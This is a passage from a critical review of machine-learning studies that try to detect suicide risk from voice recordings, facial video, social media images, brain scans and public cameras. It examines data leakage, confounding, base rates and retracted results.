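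A 2023 study of young people in Japan reported far higher accuracy. The researchers divided the face into eyes, nose and mouth regions and treated the arms and legs separately, because a large movement such as a nod can mask a small one such as a blink. They scored each region over windows of 2, 5 or 10 seconds and combined the results. They correctly classified 80% of the clips as low, medium or high risk using the best single type of signal, and 96% using the best combination.

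The 96% is a share of clips, which came from only ten people, two of them at high risk. The researchers tested each person on a model trained on the other nine, which is good practice. But when they tested either high-risk person, the model's training included only one other person at high risk. They also tried many combinations and highlighted the best. With only two people in the high-risk group, one person's habit of keeping their hands still can easily look like a sign of risk.

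Two larger studies came out in 2026. In *Identification of suicidal ideation in major depressive disorder* (Man, Au and colleagues, 2026), 99 patients with depression in Hong Kong recorded video diaries on their phones four times a day for a week. The researchers classified 38 of them as having suicidal ideation, based on one question from a depression interview. Feeling that life was not worth living was enough to count, so the label covers more than thoughts of ending one's life. Patients with ideation pulled up the corners of their lips less, but the other six facial movements did not differ between the groups.

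The best model in the study by Man and colleagues used face, voice, words, questionnaires and basic facts such as age, and had an AUC of 0.79. The best model without the recordings had an AUC of 0.74. That gap is small for a study of 99 patients, and it is between the best of ten models with the recordings and the best of ten without them. Adding the recordings raised the AUC for six of the ten types of model and lowered it for four. Man and colleagues had about 1,000 features for 99 people and no outside group to test on, and they call the results exploratory.

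Gratch and colleagues studied 66 young adults in New York State. Half had shown suicidal behaviour, including preparations as well as attempts, in the past year, and half had never had suicidal thoughts. The researchers analysed the first three minutes of a Columbia scale interview held over video. They expected suicidal participants to move their brows and mouths more and their heads less, but found no difference in any facial action unit or in head movement.

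Suicidal participants did open and close their eyes and mouths faster. Their mouths may have moved faster because people who answer "yes" on the Columbia scale get follow-up questions, so they have more to talk about.

A model using the interviewers' facial movements identified 81% of the suicidal participants, compared with 59% for a model using the participants' own. Gratch and colleagues suggest that interviewers pick up distress without being aware of it. But the interviewers also heard the answers, and someone who has just heard about a suicide attempt is likely to smile less. If that is the reason, the model is detecting a disclosure, as the model for Lebanon's helpline may have done.

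The follow-up does not settle this. Participants whose interviewers had pulled up the corners of their own lips more had more severe ideation three months later, although interviewers had done this less with suicidal participants as a group. Only 28 people took part in the follow-up, and eight of them reported suicidal behaviour.

A depression questionnaire with its suicide question removed classified 80% of the participants correctly, compared with 68% for the participants' movements and 77% for the interviewers' movements. Combining the questionnaire with selected movements raised accuracy to 86%. This gain is probably overstated, because the researchers selected movements that differed between the groups in the same people they then tested, which is a form of data leakage.

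The four studies had conflicting results on most of the measures they share. The table shows each study's findings for people at higher risk or with more severe ideation.

| Measure | Galatzer-Levy and colleagues | Japanese interviews | Man and colleagues | Gratch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 10 | 99 | 66 |
| Smiling | No link | Less | Less | No difference |
| "Disgust" | Less | More | Not reported | Not reported |
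| Head movement | Less | More turning, but slower | Not reported | No difference |
| Eyes | Not reported | More looking away | Not reported | Faster opening and closing |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies measured expressions. The Japanese study inferred disgust partly from the visible area of the nose, which also changes when a person tilts their head. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used the strength of action units. The situation matters too, since people smile for different reasons when alone with a phone than when a stranger is asking them about suicide.

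The evidence on the eyes is also mixed. *Three-dimensional facial features of suicide risk in females with depression* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people at high risk blinked less and looked away when asked about suicide. Looking away is a plausible sign of risk, but shame, anxiety, autism and cultural habits can also cause it. No single facial movement is consistent enough across these studies to serve as a warning sign. A developer who adds video to a tool should show that it improves on a short depression questionnaire.

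### Pictures people post

For *Social Media Images Can Predict Suicide Risk Using Interpretable Large Language-Vision Models* (2024, first published online in 2023), Badian, Ophir and colleagues recruited people in 2018 through an online marketplace for paid tasks. The participants filled in the Columbia scale and agreed to share a year of Facebook activity. After removing poor-quality responses, the researchers had 841 users and 177,220 images. They labelled 92 users (11%) as high risk because their answers indicated severe ideation.

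The researchers described the images with CLIP, a neural network trained to match pictures with captions. They wrote 24 short descriptions, such as "a photo of a sad person", and grouped them into nine tasks. For each task, CLIP assigns every description a probability, and these add up to 1. A picture of a birthday party might get 0.8 for "family", 0.1 for "friends" and 0.1 for the other relationships. The tasks about emotions and relationships applied only to pictures with people in them.

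Averaging over all of a user's pictures gave 24 numbers per person, x₁ to x₂₄. A logistic regression then turned these into a probability of high risk:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₄x₂₄))

The weights w and the constant b work as they do in the linear classifier for voice. If a weight is positive, more pictures of that kind raise the predicted risk, so a reader can see what the model relies on. The researchers trained the model on 634 users, tested it on the other 207, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

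The result was an AUC of 0.720, not 72% accuracy. The paper's effect size of 0.82 confirms this, because two bell curves of equal width whose averages are 0.82 standard deviations apart give an AUC of 0.72.

At the threshold the researchers chose, sensitivity was 51.5%, so the model missed almost half of the high-risk users. Specificity was 82.9%. The positive predictive value was 29.5%, so about seven in ten flagged users were not at high risk. Accuracy works out to about 79%, lower than the 89% from flagging nobody.

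The paper gives a narrow margin of error for the AUC, 0.716 to 0.724, which measures how precisely the researchers averaged their results over 1,000 splits of the same 841 people. Because only 92 users were high-risk, the AUC could vary more in a new sample of the same size, from about 0.66 to 0.78 by a standard approximation.

Using plain descriptions did not reduce accuracy. A common image network, ResNet, had an AUC of 0.623, and CLIP's raw output without the descriptions had 0.696. High-risk users posted darker and more negative pictures, more selfies and fewer family pictures, which fits the theory that isolation and painful emotions contribute to suicide risk. But they also scored higher for pictures of friends and lower for sadness in group pictures, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

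Age and income may explain part of the result. The high-risk users were about four years younger on average (33 compared with 37), and their average income was about $13,000 lower. Younger people may well take more selfies and post fewer family pictures whatever their mood. As with voice, a buyer would need to see how well age and income alone predict risk.

The model estimates how people answered a questionnaire at the end of the year in which they posted the pictures, rather than a later outcome, despite the word "predict" in the title. The researchers contrast their AUC with the 0.56 to 0.58 typical of 50 years of suicide research, but that research mostly tried to predict later outcomes, which is harder. Their sample was 83% women, and all participants had agreed to share their accounts. Most users of a platform that scanned everyone's pictures would not have given that consent.

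### Portraits of people who later died

In *Facial image analysis for automated suicide risk detection with deep neural networks*, Rashed, Atwa and colleagues (2024) classified social media profile photographs of people with known suicide outcomes. A neural network classified 68% of the full pictures correctly. A different model classified 76.6% correctly when the pictures were cropped to the face. It used a pretrained network to turn each face into numbers and a support vector machine to classify them.

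Differences in the age and source of the pictures, rather than in suicide risk, could explain such a result. Pictures of people who have died are often older, because their accounts stop changing, and researchers may find them through memorial pages or news reports. The comparison pictures may come from active accounts with newer cameras. Suppose that 80% of the pictures of people who died have low resolution, compared with 35% of the others. With groups of equal size, a model that detected only low resolution would correctly classify 80% of the people who died and 65% of the others. Its overall accuracy would be 72.5%, in the middle of the range that Rashed and colleagues reported.

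Age and sex can also confound the results. If the people who died were older than the comparison group, or more of them were men, wrinkles and beards would help the model tell the groups apart. Lighting affects how tired or sad a face looks, and it varies with the phone, the time of day and the filters in fashion. Cropping removes clothes and backgrounds, but enlarging a small face to a standard size blurs it, and the blur can reveal what kind of source the picture came from.

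Rashed and colleagues used three methods that highlight the parts of a face that most affected a prediction. These can show that the area around the eyes mattered, but not whether this was because of the person's expression, their age or a shadow. A more convincing study would match the two groups on age, sex, year and source of the picture, then test the model on photographs from another platform. It would also repeat the test with the faces covered, because a model that still did well would be using something other than the face.

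Yang and colleagues scanned 203 inpatients with depression in Beijing with the same 3D camera, which avoided most problems of source and lighting. The at-risk group was the 110 patients who had current suicidal ideation or a history of self-harm or suicide attempts. Only one of 47 facial measurements differed between the groups. The distance from nose to upper lip was 0.7 millimetres shorter in the at-risk group, but chance alone would produce about two differences in 47 tests. The at-risk group also had more women (62% compared with 46%), and women tend to have smaller faces. A further analysis had its main finding in the depth of the groove above the lip, with a p value of 0.068 after correction. The study gives no reason to think that face shape reveals suicide risk, but it does not rule out a signal in photographs, because the scans did not measure expression.

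### Brain scans

The best-known result from medical images has been retracted. In 2017, Just, Pan and colleagues, in *Machine learning of neural representations of suicide and emotion concepts*, scanned 17 people with suicidal ideation and 17 without while they thought about words such as "death" and "praise". They reported that a simple classifier assigned 31 of the 34 people to the correct group, an accuracy of 91%. A scan contains thousands of measurements, so with 34 people it is easy to find some that separate the groups by chance. Dukart and colleagues (2021) warned in a critique that researchers need to keep test data strictly separate and make few subjective choices. Verstynen and Kording (2023), in *Overfitting to 'predict' suicidal ideation*, argued that the model had learned quirks of these participants. The original researchers withdrew the paper in a *Retraction Note* (2023),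 and Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023) attributes the decision to flawed methods. The 91% figure should therefore not be used to support any product. Just has since led a larger study, which PsyPost describes in *How mindreading AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts*. It compared 89 young adults who had ideation with 65 who had no history of mental illness, so a difference in brain activity could reflect depression or anxiety instead of suicidal thoughts.

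### Cameras in public places

Researchers are also developing software to detect signs of risk in footage from public cameras. *Suicide Risk Assessment from AI-powered Video Surveillance* (Naimi, Bouachir and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 66 people in the minutes before a suicide attempt and of 190 other people. The software follows each person, works out their posture and movements, and combines eight measures into a score, without using clothing or other aspects of appearance. The recordings are labelled by whether an attempt followed within minutes, so the study comes closer to predicting behaviour than any of the interview studies.

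The system had an AUC of 0.83. It flagged 63% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and 9.8% of the others. Sensitivity typically varied by about 23 percentage points between the ten rounds of testing. Many of the misses happened because the system lost track of people. When the researchers replaced the automatic tracking with manual annotations, sensitivity rose to 80%.

Even these figures may be optimistic. One of the eight measures compares each person with a pattern averaged from at-risk people in the same dataset. Unless the researchers recalculated that pattern without the test cases in every round, the model had information about the people it was being tested on. The dataset was also too small to check whether errors differed by age or sex.

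About one in four people in the recordings was at risk, but almost nobody who passes a public camera is at risk. If the false alarm rate stayed at 9.8%, the software would wrongly flag about 980 of every 10,000 people who were not at risk. Naimi and colleagues have not yet tried the system live, so nobody knows how many of those alarms staff could check in time, or how people would react to being approached.

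## Testing a model on people it was not trained on

A model can score well by recognising the people in its training recordings, without learning anything about suicide risk. To rule this out, an evaluator would run five tests, starting with the easiest: splitting the recordings by person, holding out a test set, matching the at-risk and comparison groups, trying the model at another site and in another language, and comparing it with asking people directly about suicidal thoughts. Most published voice studies stop after the first or second test.

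### Splitting by person

Voice datasets usually contain several recordings of each speaker. For example, *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans* (2021) used 588 recordings from 124 veterans, or nearly five each. If researchers randomly set aside one in five recordings for testing, most of the veterans in the test set would also be in the training set. The model could then recognise a voice and repeat the label it had learned for that speaker. As long as each veteran's label stayed the same across recordings, the model could score very well even if the labels were random.

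If one person's recordings appear in both the training and test sets, the model has information it would not have in real use, which makes its results look better than they are. This is called data leakage, and keeping all of a person's recordings on the same side of the split prevents it. Lyu and colleagues divided their 96 students into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group (five-fold cross-validation). They kept all 16 sentences from each student in the same group, so the model was always tested on voices that were new to it. It achieved an AUC of 0.813 and missed 13 of the 48 students with suicidal ideation.

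Leakage can also happen when researchers use the test group's labels to choose features, settings or a threshold. Lyu and colleagues avoided this too by choosing their 16 features again in each round, using only the training students' data.

### Two helpline studies with near-perfect scores

The two highest AUCs that Marie and colleagues list, 0.97 and 0.985, both come from one Australian research group's work on helpline calls in 2022. The study that reported 0.97 had 120 callers and used psychological distress as its label, so it is not direct evidence about suicide risk.

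The 0.985 comes from *Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers*, in which Iyer, Nedeljkovic and Meyer compared 77 calls at imminent risk with 204 at low risk. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing would score about 0.27 on these calls. The paper gives the AUC, a different measure, as 1.0. The researchers cut the callers' speech into 470,032 overlapping frames of 40 milliseconds and report that their model classified 99.85% of them correctly. A frame that short holds at most about one speech sound, so it would be surprising if it showed whether the speaker had a suicide plan.

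Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, object that the Australian group analysed frames independently, which is unusual, and did not validate the model on an independent test set. The group's 2022 paper partly answers this objection. Iyer and colleagues describe holding out one caller at a time, training on the other 280 and testing on the held-out caller's frames. If their software did this, the model was never tested on a caller it had been trained on.

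However, the researchers used the same 281 calls for everything else. They cut 36 features to 11 in earlier analyses that do not appear to have held out any callers, and they used the held-out callers' results to choose the threshold. Both steps leak some information, but with so few features and so many callers, neither would normally turn a modest result into a near-perfect one.

Three other details in the paper are harder to explain:

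- All 700 misclassified frames belonged to one caller. The model was therefore right about every frame from the other 280 callers, although anyone's voice varies from moment to moment, so some errors should have been scattered among them. This pattern would make sense if the researchers gave each caller one answer and then counted it once per frame.
- A related statistical model, using 12 of the same features, explained only 12% of the variation in risk between segments of speech.
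- The researchers started with 1,752,618 frames and removed 1,283,286 silent ones, which leaves 469,332. That is exactly the number they report as correctly classified, out of a total that is 700 higher.

A term in the model for each call might explain these results. Such a term can memorise the label of any call in the training data, so leaving held-out callers in that data by mistake could produce results like these. The paper does not show that this happened, but a buyer should not rely on the 99.85% until another team has run the finished model on new calls.

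### Holding out a test set

Cross-validation uses everyone for both training and testing, in different rounds. This suits small samples, but the result becomes too optimistic if researchers try many models and report the best. Lyu and colleagues compared seven models, with AUCs from 0.629 to 0.813, and had no other students on whom to test the best one. They give a range of 0.77 to 0.84 for its AUC. With 48 people in each group, a standard approximation gives a wider range of about 0.73 to 0.90, even before allowing for the choice among seven models.

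A stricter approach is to set some people aside at the start, make every modelling decision without their data, and test the final model on them once. Nested cross-validation is another option, and it repeats all the tuning inside each round. Of the 29 classifier studies that Marie and colleagues reviewed, six held out a test set in some form and one used nested cross-validation.

Su and colleagues held out a test set. They began with 525 calls about suicide to a hotline in northwest China. Two raters had to agree on the level of risk, and the researchers dropped calls in which the caller was unclear or the counsellor had not completed the assessment. That left 164 calls, 62 from callers at high risk and 102 from callers at low risk. Callers at low risk had suicidal ideation but no plan. Those at high risk had a plan and were preparing to act within 72 hours, or had attempted suicide in the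 previous two weeks.

The researchers then extracted 273 clips, averaging about six seconds, in which callers talked about suicide. They put 80% of the calls in the training set and 20% in the test set, keeping all clips from a call in the same set. Because the hotline is anonymous, someone who called twice could still have been in both sets.

The researchers trained four kinds of model on 50 basic features, such as pitch, jitter and MFCCs. They also trained the same four kinds on 50 features chosen from the 6,373 in the ComParE set.

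| Model | Accuracy, 50 basic features | Accuracy, 50 features chosen from 6,373 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44% | 61% |
| Support vector machine | 49% | 58% |
| Random forest | 44% | 75% |
| Gradient boosting | 38% | 63% |
| Answering "low risk" for every clip | About 63% | About 63% |

The last row is not in the paper. Most of the published scores are consistent with a test set of about 57 clips, 21 of them high-risk, so labelling every clip "low risk" would be right for about 36. Of the eight models, only the random forest clearly beat that. It was right for about 43 clips and caught 16 of the 21 high-risk ones. But its lead is only about seven clips, the test clips came from only about 33 calls, and it was the best of several attempts.

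Leakage may explain some of the rise from 49% to 75%. Su and colleagues chose the 50 features most closely related to the labels. They describe this step before the split and do not say they used only the training calls. If they used all 273 clips, the test labels influenced which features they chose. Even if none of the 6,373 features had any connection with risk, about 64 would look related to it by chance at the 1% significance level, more than the 50 they chose. The basic features did not go through this selection, so they could not have benefited from it. Repeating the selection on the training calls alone would show whether leakage contributed to the rise.

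### Matching the groups

All three of these studies removed people who would be hard to classify before they tested a model.

| Study | Starting point | Analysed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues | 532 calls | 281 | All 236 calls at moderate risk, among others |
| Su and colleagues | 525 calls | 164 | Calls with unclear risk or an incomplete assessment |
| Lyu and colleagues | 715 students | 96 | Students who seemed to conceal, those whose positive screen was not confirmed, and most of those who screened negative |

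A case-control study usually makes a tool look better than it will be in use, because it compares clear cases with clear non-cases. Su and colleagues present their strict exclusions as a strength, and clean labels do help in training. But unclear calls matter most in testing, because those are the ones a counsellor would want help with. It would be better to train on clear calls and test on every incoming call, with raters working harder to label the difficult ones.

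The hotline study has a similar problem because raters had to pick out clips in which callers talked about suicide. A live system would have to find those moments too, and by then the counsellor would have heard the same words. The model might still help judge how urgent the risk is, but it has not been shown to detect risk in callers who never mention suicide.

Lyu and colleagues excluded students who seemed to be concealing suicide risk, so their AUC of 0.813 does not measure how well the method works for the group it is meant to reach. They could have left those students out of training but still recorded them, interviewed them later, and reported their results separately.

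The groups should also be similar in age and sex. In the hotline study, 43% of the high-risk clips came from callers aged 12 to 18, compared with 26% of the low-risk clips. Men and boys accounted for 47% of the high-risk clips and 34% of the low-risk clips. A rule that labelled every clip from a 12- to 18-year-old high risk and the rest low risk would have been right for 162 of the 273 clips, or 59%. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for age or sex.

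The students with suicidal ideation in the study by Lyu and colleagues were about a year older than the others (19.3 compared with 18.3). If the ages follow bell curves, predicting ideation from age alone would give an AUC of about 0.69. Voices change little between 18 and 19, so the model probably did not detect age directly. But older students might differ in other ways, such as where they live and record. A fairer study would have picked comparison students of the same age.

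Matching on diagnosis is harder but more useful, because many signs of suicide risk in the voice are also signs of depression. Marie and colleagues put accuracy at around 60% in some studies that compared suicidal people with depressed people who were not at risk. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 60 patients aged 12 to 35 with depression or bipolar disorder for the main comparison in *A Machine Learning-Based Case–Control Study on Suicide Risk Identification*. They divided the patients by their score on the suicide module of a psychiatric interview and kept those with intermediate scores. The best model combined sound with word counts from answers to negative questions and was right 78% of the time.

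That is stronger evidence than a similar score against healthy volunteers. However, Lin and colleagues excluded anyone in a severe current crisis and recorded everyone in a soundproof laboratory. People with the same diagnosis can also differ greatly in how depressed they are, so a model might still detect the severity of depression instead of suicide risk.

The recordings of at-risk and comparison speakers also need to match. Iyer and Meyer, in *Detection of Suicide Risk Using Vocal Characteristics* (2022), found that much of the older research reused the same few collections of tapes. One contained interviews with depressed people who had answered an advertisement for low-cost psychotherapy. Another contained therapy sessions and recorded notes from people who attempted or died by suicide soon afterwards. Several studies used both. If most of the at-risk voices came from one collection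 and most of the comparison voices from the other, a model could separate them by microphone, room or tape noise.

In a 2007 study that Marie and colleagues reviewed, correcting for the recording environment made the classifier less accurate. The classifier may have been relying partly on the room, or the correction may have removed some real signs of risk.

### Trying another site and language

Even a well-matched test set usually comes from the same clinic, school or hotline as the training data. If a buyer installs the tool elsewhere, the phones, questions, accents and reasons for calling will be different.

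In 2023, Pillai and colleagues tested models across four groups of people recorded on mobile phones: 43 with major depression, 178 students, 356 who heard voices and 209 with persecutory thoughts. Marie and colleagues report that the AUCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.68 across these datasets, and that performance fell when the researchers moved a model from one dataset to another. Lyu and colleagues also conclude from the study that a model can perform well within one dataset and poorly on another. They have not yet tested their own model this way, since all their students came from one university.

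Phone audio is one reason to expect a drop in accuracy, because hotlines often record at 8,000 samples per second, which loses every frequency above 4,000 Hz. Su and colleagues think this may be why their basic features, taken from research on interviews, did so badly on their calls. Language is another reason, because pitch distinguishes words in Mandarin, so a pitch feature that works in English may work differently there. Of the 33 studies in the review by Marie and colleagues, 24 involved English speakers and only three involved Mandarin speakers.

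*Integrating speech biomarkers and large language models for adolescent suicide risk detection*, from June 2026, moved a model from voice recorders to a phone app. Accuracy fell from 81% on the recorder data to 78% on the app data, and macro-F1 fell further, from 0.81 to 0.72. The paper calls this external validation, but the researchers had fine-tuned the model on app recordings first. The result shows that a developer can adapt the model to a new device if labelled recordings are available, but not how well the model would perform when a school first installs it. To measure that, the developer would have to freeze the model, including its threshold, and then test it at the new site.

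In the same study, accuracy also depended on which suicide scale the researchers used to label the data. With a different scale, accuracy on the recorder data was 76% instead of 81%.

Results can also change over time at a single site. In a 2023 study of 104 patients with mood disorders, Min and colleagues used changes in patients' voices to detect worsening suicidality. Marie and colleagues report an AUC of 0.67 for the first two months and 0.56, close to guessing, for the next two. A service would therefore need to repeat its tests after installing a tool.

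### Comparing the tool with simply asking

A voice tool is only worth adding if it finds people whom a direct question would miss. Few studies can show whether a tool does this, because their labels come from direct questions. Iyer and colleagues counted a call as imminent risk when the caller said yes to three questions, on whether they had suicidal thoughts, a plan and the means available. Counsellors and researchers then checked the rating. A model trained on these labels can at best reproduce what the counsellor learned by asking.

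The veterans' study has the same limit. *Utilizing digital predictive biomarkers to identify Veteran suicide risk* (2022) reports 86% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and describes this as comparable with traditional screening tools. But the labels came from a questionnaire that the veterans filled in with each recording, so the questionnaire would match them by definition. If the model correctly flagged a veteran who hid suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire, the researchers would have counted that as a false alarm.

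In *Non Invasive Suicide Risk Prediction Through Speech Analysis*, Amiriparian and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 66.2% from speech alone and 94.4% from speech plus other information about the patients. With 20 patients, these percentages fit 13 correct answers from speech alone and 19 with the other information. Coin tosses would get at least 13 of 20 right about one time in eight, so the speech-only result is weak evidence that speech helps predict suicide risk.

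Marie and colleagues report that the additions included past suicide attempts, access to lethal means, hopelessness, trauma, substance abuse and depression scores. *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* (2024) describes the label as a doctor's judgement on a mental health scale. A doctor judging suicide risk would normally consider many of the same facts, so the model may have partly reconstructed how the doctor reached the rating.

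How much the voice recording added depends on how many patients the history and questionnaires alone classified correctly, and that result is missing. If they classified 19 correctly, the recording added nothing. If they classified 16 correctly, it added three correct classifications, which would be interesting but could easily be luck in a group of 20.

In a fair comparison, researchers would ask all participants directly about suicidal thoughts and record their voices at the same visit. Interviewers who had seen neither the answers nor the model's scores would then assess each participant and follow them up. The most important result would be how well the model performed among people who had answered "no". Measuring this would require far more participants than most existing studies have, because only a few of those people would turn out to have suicidal ideation.

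### Sample sizes and risk of bias

The 33 studies that Marie and colleagues reviewed ranged from 16 to 1,179 participants, with a median of 67. If a study of median size had 34 people at risk and the model flagged 27 of them, the model's measured sensitivity would be 79%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. The range would be much wider for a subgroup defined by sex, age or diagnosis.

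Some of the best results come from the smallest studies. A 2007 study reported 90% accuracy from the voices of 20 people, while Cui and colleagues, with 1,179 pupils, reached 76% from sound alone. The studies differ in other ways, but small studies would produce this pattern if their results varied widely and researchers mostly published the good ones.

The studies are also not fully independent of one another, since 13 of the 33 came from Vanderbilt University. Marie and colleagues do not formally rate each study for bias in their main text, but they criticise the field for its varied methods, inconsistent reporting and lack of follow-up.

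Iyer and Meyer did rate the risk of bias in the 21 studies in their 2022 review, which overlaps with the later one. They judged it high in 12 studies and moderate in nine. In *Speech Emotion Recognition in Mental Health* (2025), Jordan, Terrisse and colleagues rated most of their 14 studies, three of which concerned suicide risk, as having a low risk of bias, but found a high risk in how five of them had selected patients. Three of those five had recruited only from clinical populations, with no healthy comparison group, but a clinical population is the right group to study for a tool that has to pick out suicidal patients in a psychiatric clinic.

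## Checking scores against later attempts and deaths, and counting false alarms

Most labels in voice and image studies describe how someone was on the day of the recording. To test whether a score predicts later suicide attempts or deaths, researchers have to record people first and then track what happens to them. Few have done this with voices, and none has yet shown that a voice tool predicts either outcome well enough for a service to rely on it.

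### Callers to the Beijing hotline

The largest voice studies with data on later outcomes come from a hotline in Beijing. Its operators rate callers on a suicide risk scale from 0 to 16, then phone them over the following months to ask whether they have attempted suicide. *An Exploratory Deep Learning Approach for Predicting Subsequent Suicidal Acts* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) started with 8,838 callers from 2015 to 2017. Within 12 months, 746 of them (8.4%) had shown suicidal behaviour, probably attempts in most cases, since callers usually reported it themselves.

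The researchers combined these 746 callers with 803 who had shown no such behaviour. They used Whisper to turn the first half hour of each call into numbers, 30 seconds at a time, and trained a model to predict both the operator's rating and the later outcome. They tested it on 310 callers, half of whom later showed suicidal behaviour. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the last column is added for comparison.

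| | Operators' scale | Speech model | Flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged, of 155 | 121 | 132 | 155 |
| Wrongly flagged, of 155 | 76 | 84 | 155 |
| F1 | 69% | 71% | 67% |

F1 is twice the product of sensitivity and positive predictive value, divided by their sum. It ignores people whom a tool correctly leaves unflagged, so a tool that flags everyone scores 67% when half the group has the outcome. The model beat the scale by three correct answers among 310 callers. Song and colleagues give a margin of error of less than half a percentage point for the model's F1, but with so few callers a realistic range is about 66% to 76%.

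The model's lead over the scale disappears at the hotline's true base rate. Among 1,000 ordinary callers, about 84 would later show suicidal behaviour. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the scale would flag 515 callers, 66 of them correctly, and the model would flag 568, 72 of them correctly. Both would have an F1 of 22% and flag more than half of all callers. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their balanced sample differs from real life, but argue that this does not bias the study because they tested the model on separate callers. But those callers had the same artificial balance, so the test could not reveal the problem.

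*Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis*, a second study from the same hotline and years, reports a much larger gain. It included 1,284 callers, probably many of them the same people. The researchers transcribed each call, which lasted about an hour on average, and had a small language model on their own computers summarise the transcript piece by piece. They removed identifying details from the summaries before giving them to GPT-4, along with six example callers whose outcomes were known. GPT-4 scored each caller on the same 0-to-16 range as the operators, and the researchers averaged its score with the operators'. On the test set, the average had an F1 of 76%, compared with 49% for the operators' scale alone.

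The test set had 46 callers, of whom 20 later showed suicidal behaviour. However, the percentages for the scale and for the average are only consistent with a smaller group of 37, of whom 15 later showed suicidal behaviour. In that group, the scale correctly flagged 9 of the 15 and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 22, which is no better than chance. Flagging everyone would have given an F1 of 58%. The same scale did better than chance among Song and colleagues' 310 callers, so much of the 27-point gain probably comes from the scale doing unusually badly in a small group.

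The averaged score correctly flagged 13 of the 15 and wrongly flagged 6 of the 22. If those rates held at the hotline's true base rate, about 23% of the score's flags would be right, compared with 13% for the scale in the larger study. That would be a useful improvement, worth testing on several hundred new callers with a newer language model. GPT-4 alone had an F1 of 75%, but that was measured on all 46 callers, so it is unclear whether adding the operators' ratings helped.

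A future study should also state the follow-up period clearly. The paper describes it as 12 months in one place and as ending after 90 days in another. Predicting attempts over three months is a different task from predicting them over a year, and the base rates differ.

### How help after a call blurs the outcome

The hotline's staff try to prevent the outcome that the researchers want to predict. Song and colleagues report that every caller rated high-risk received a structured intervention during the call. Operators may draw up a safety plan with the caller or contact family or the police, and they offer support again in follow-up calls.

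Suppose operators rate 100 callers as high-risk, 30 of whom would attempt suicide without help. If help prevents 10 of those attempts, researchers find 20 attempts at follow-up and count the other 80 callers as false alarms, although 10 of those warnings were correct and led to effective help. The measured positive predictive value is 20% instead of 30%.

This makes comparisons between the scale and a model unfair to the scale. A high rating on the scale led to help, which may have prevented an attempt that would otherwise have happened. The models' scores could not affect anyone's care because the researchers calculated them years later. Nobody knows how many attempts the hotline prevented, so the size of this effect cannot be determined.

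Operators' help can also distort what a model learns in training. If operators give the most help to the callers who sound most desperate, and it works, the model may learn to associate a desperate voice with a good outcome. A service that used such a model to decide who needs less support could take away the help that had kept those callers safe. The recordings also contain part of the operator's response. Operators' questions about suicide plans were among the moments that most influenced Song and colleagues' model, so the model was partly using the operator's own assessment.

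Withholding help to get cleaner data would be unethical, but a hotline can record what help each caller received and when. Researchers can then compare callers with similar ratings who received different amounts of help. Developers should make clear that their model estimates risk under the care callers received at the time, because the estimates may be wrong if that care changes.

### Recordings of people who later died

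*Prediction of suicide using web based voice recordings analyzed by artificial intelligence* (Krautz, Volkening and colleagues, 2025) uses death by suicide as the outcome. The researchers collected public web recordings of people who later died by suicide, matched them with recordings of other people, and trained models on how the speech sounded. The AUC was 0.74 overall. For people who died within 12 months of the recording, it was 0.85, with an accuracy of 76%.

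The stronger result close to death would make sense if the voice reflects a person's current state. But the 12-month group was only a subset of the people who died, and the researchers highlighted the best of several models and feature sets, so some of the increase could be due to chance.

Web recordings are also hard to match on everything that matters. Someone talking about a personal crisis sounds different from someone giving a lecture, even if they are the same age and sex and use the same microphone. People with public recordings may also differ from most patients. Because the study started from known deaths, it can't show how many living people a tool would flag for each death it predicted. Testing the frozen model on a large set of existing clinical recordings, with deaths taken from official records, would provide much better evidence.

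### Patients whose voices changed over time

People's voices differ for many reasons unrelated to suicide risk, so comparing a patient with their own earlier recordings is appealing. Min, Shin and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Acoustic Analysis of Speech for Screening for Suicide Risk* with patients who had depression or bipolar disorder at a hospital in Seoul. They recorded interviews at the start and after 2, 4, 8 and 12 months.

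Their first model compared patients with one another and had an AUC of 0.62, even though it also used age, sex and past suicide attempts. The second used changes in each patient's voice between two visits to detect whether suicidality had worsened. Over the first two months, it correctly flagged 15 of the 22 patients who had worsened and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 55. When the researchers tested it on the next two months, it correctly flagged only 4 of 17 and wrongly flagged 8 of 38, and its AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56. The model was right for 34 of the 55 patients in this later period, but predicting that nobody had worsened would have been right for 38.

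Changes in medication may explain part of the drop. During the first two months, the average dose of antipsychotics rose in patients who worsened and fell in the others. These drugs can affect the voice, so the model may have partly detected the change in dose. Over the next two months, dose changes did not differ clearly between the groups, and the model performed poorly. With so few patients, this could be a coincidence, but future studies should test how well medication changes alone identify patients who worsen.

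Min and colleagues describe the model as predicting worsening, but the study tested detection, because the second recording came at the end of each two-month period, after any attempt in that period. The label was also broad, since patients counted as worse if they had attempted suicide, injured themselves, or scored at least 25% higher on a questionnaire about suicidal ideation. The researchers point out that this threshold included a rise from 3 to 4 points but excluded a rise from 15 to 18.

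### What much larger studies of health records found

Researchers have far more evidence on predicting attempts and deaths from health records than from voice or images. Spittal and colleagues combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Most of the studies used health, insurance and registry records, and most were cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients.

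| Outcome and type of study | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Either outcome, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

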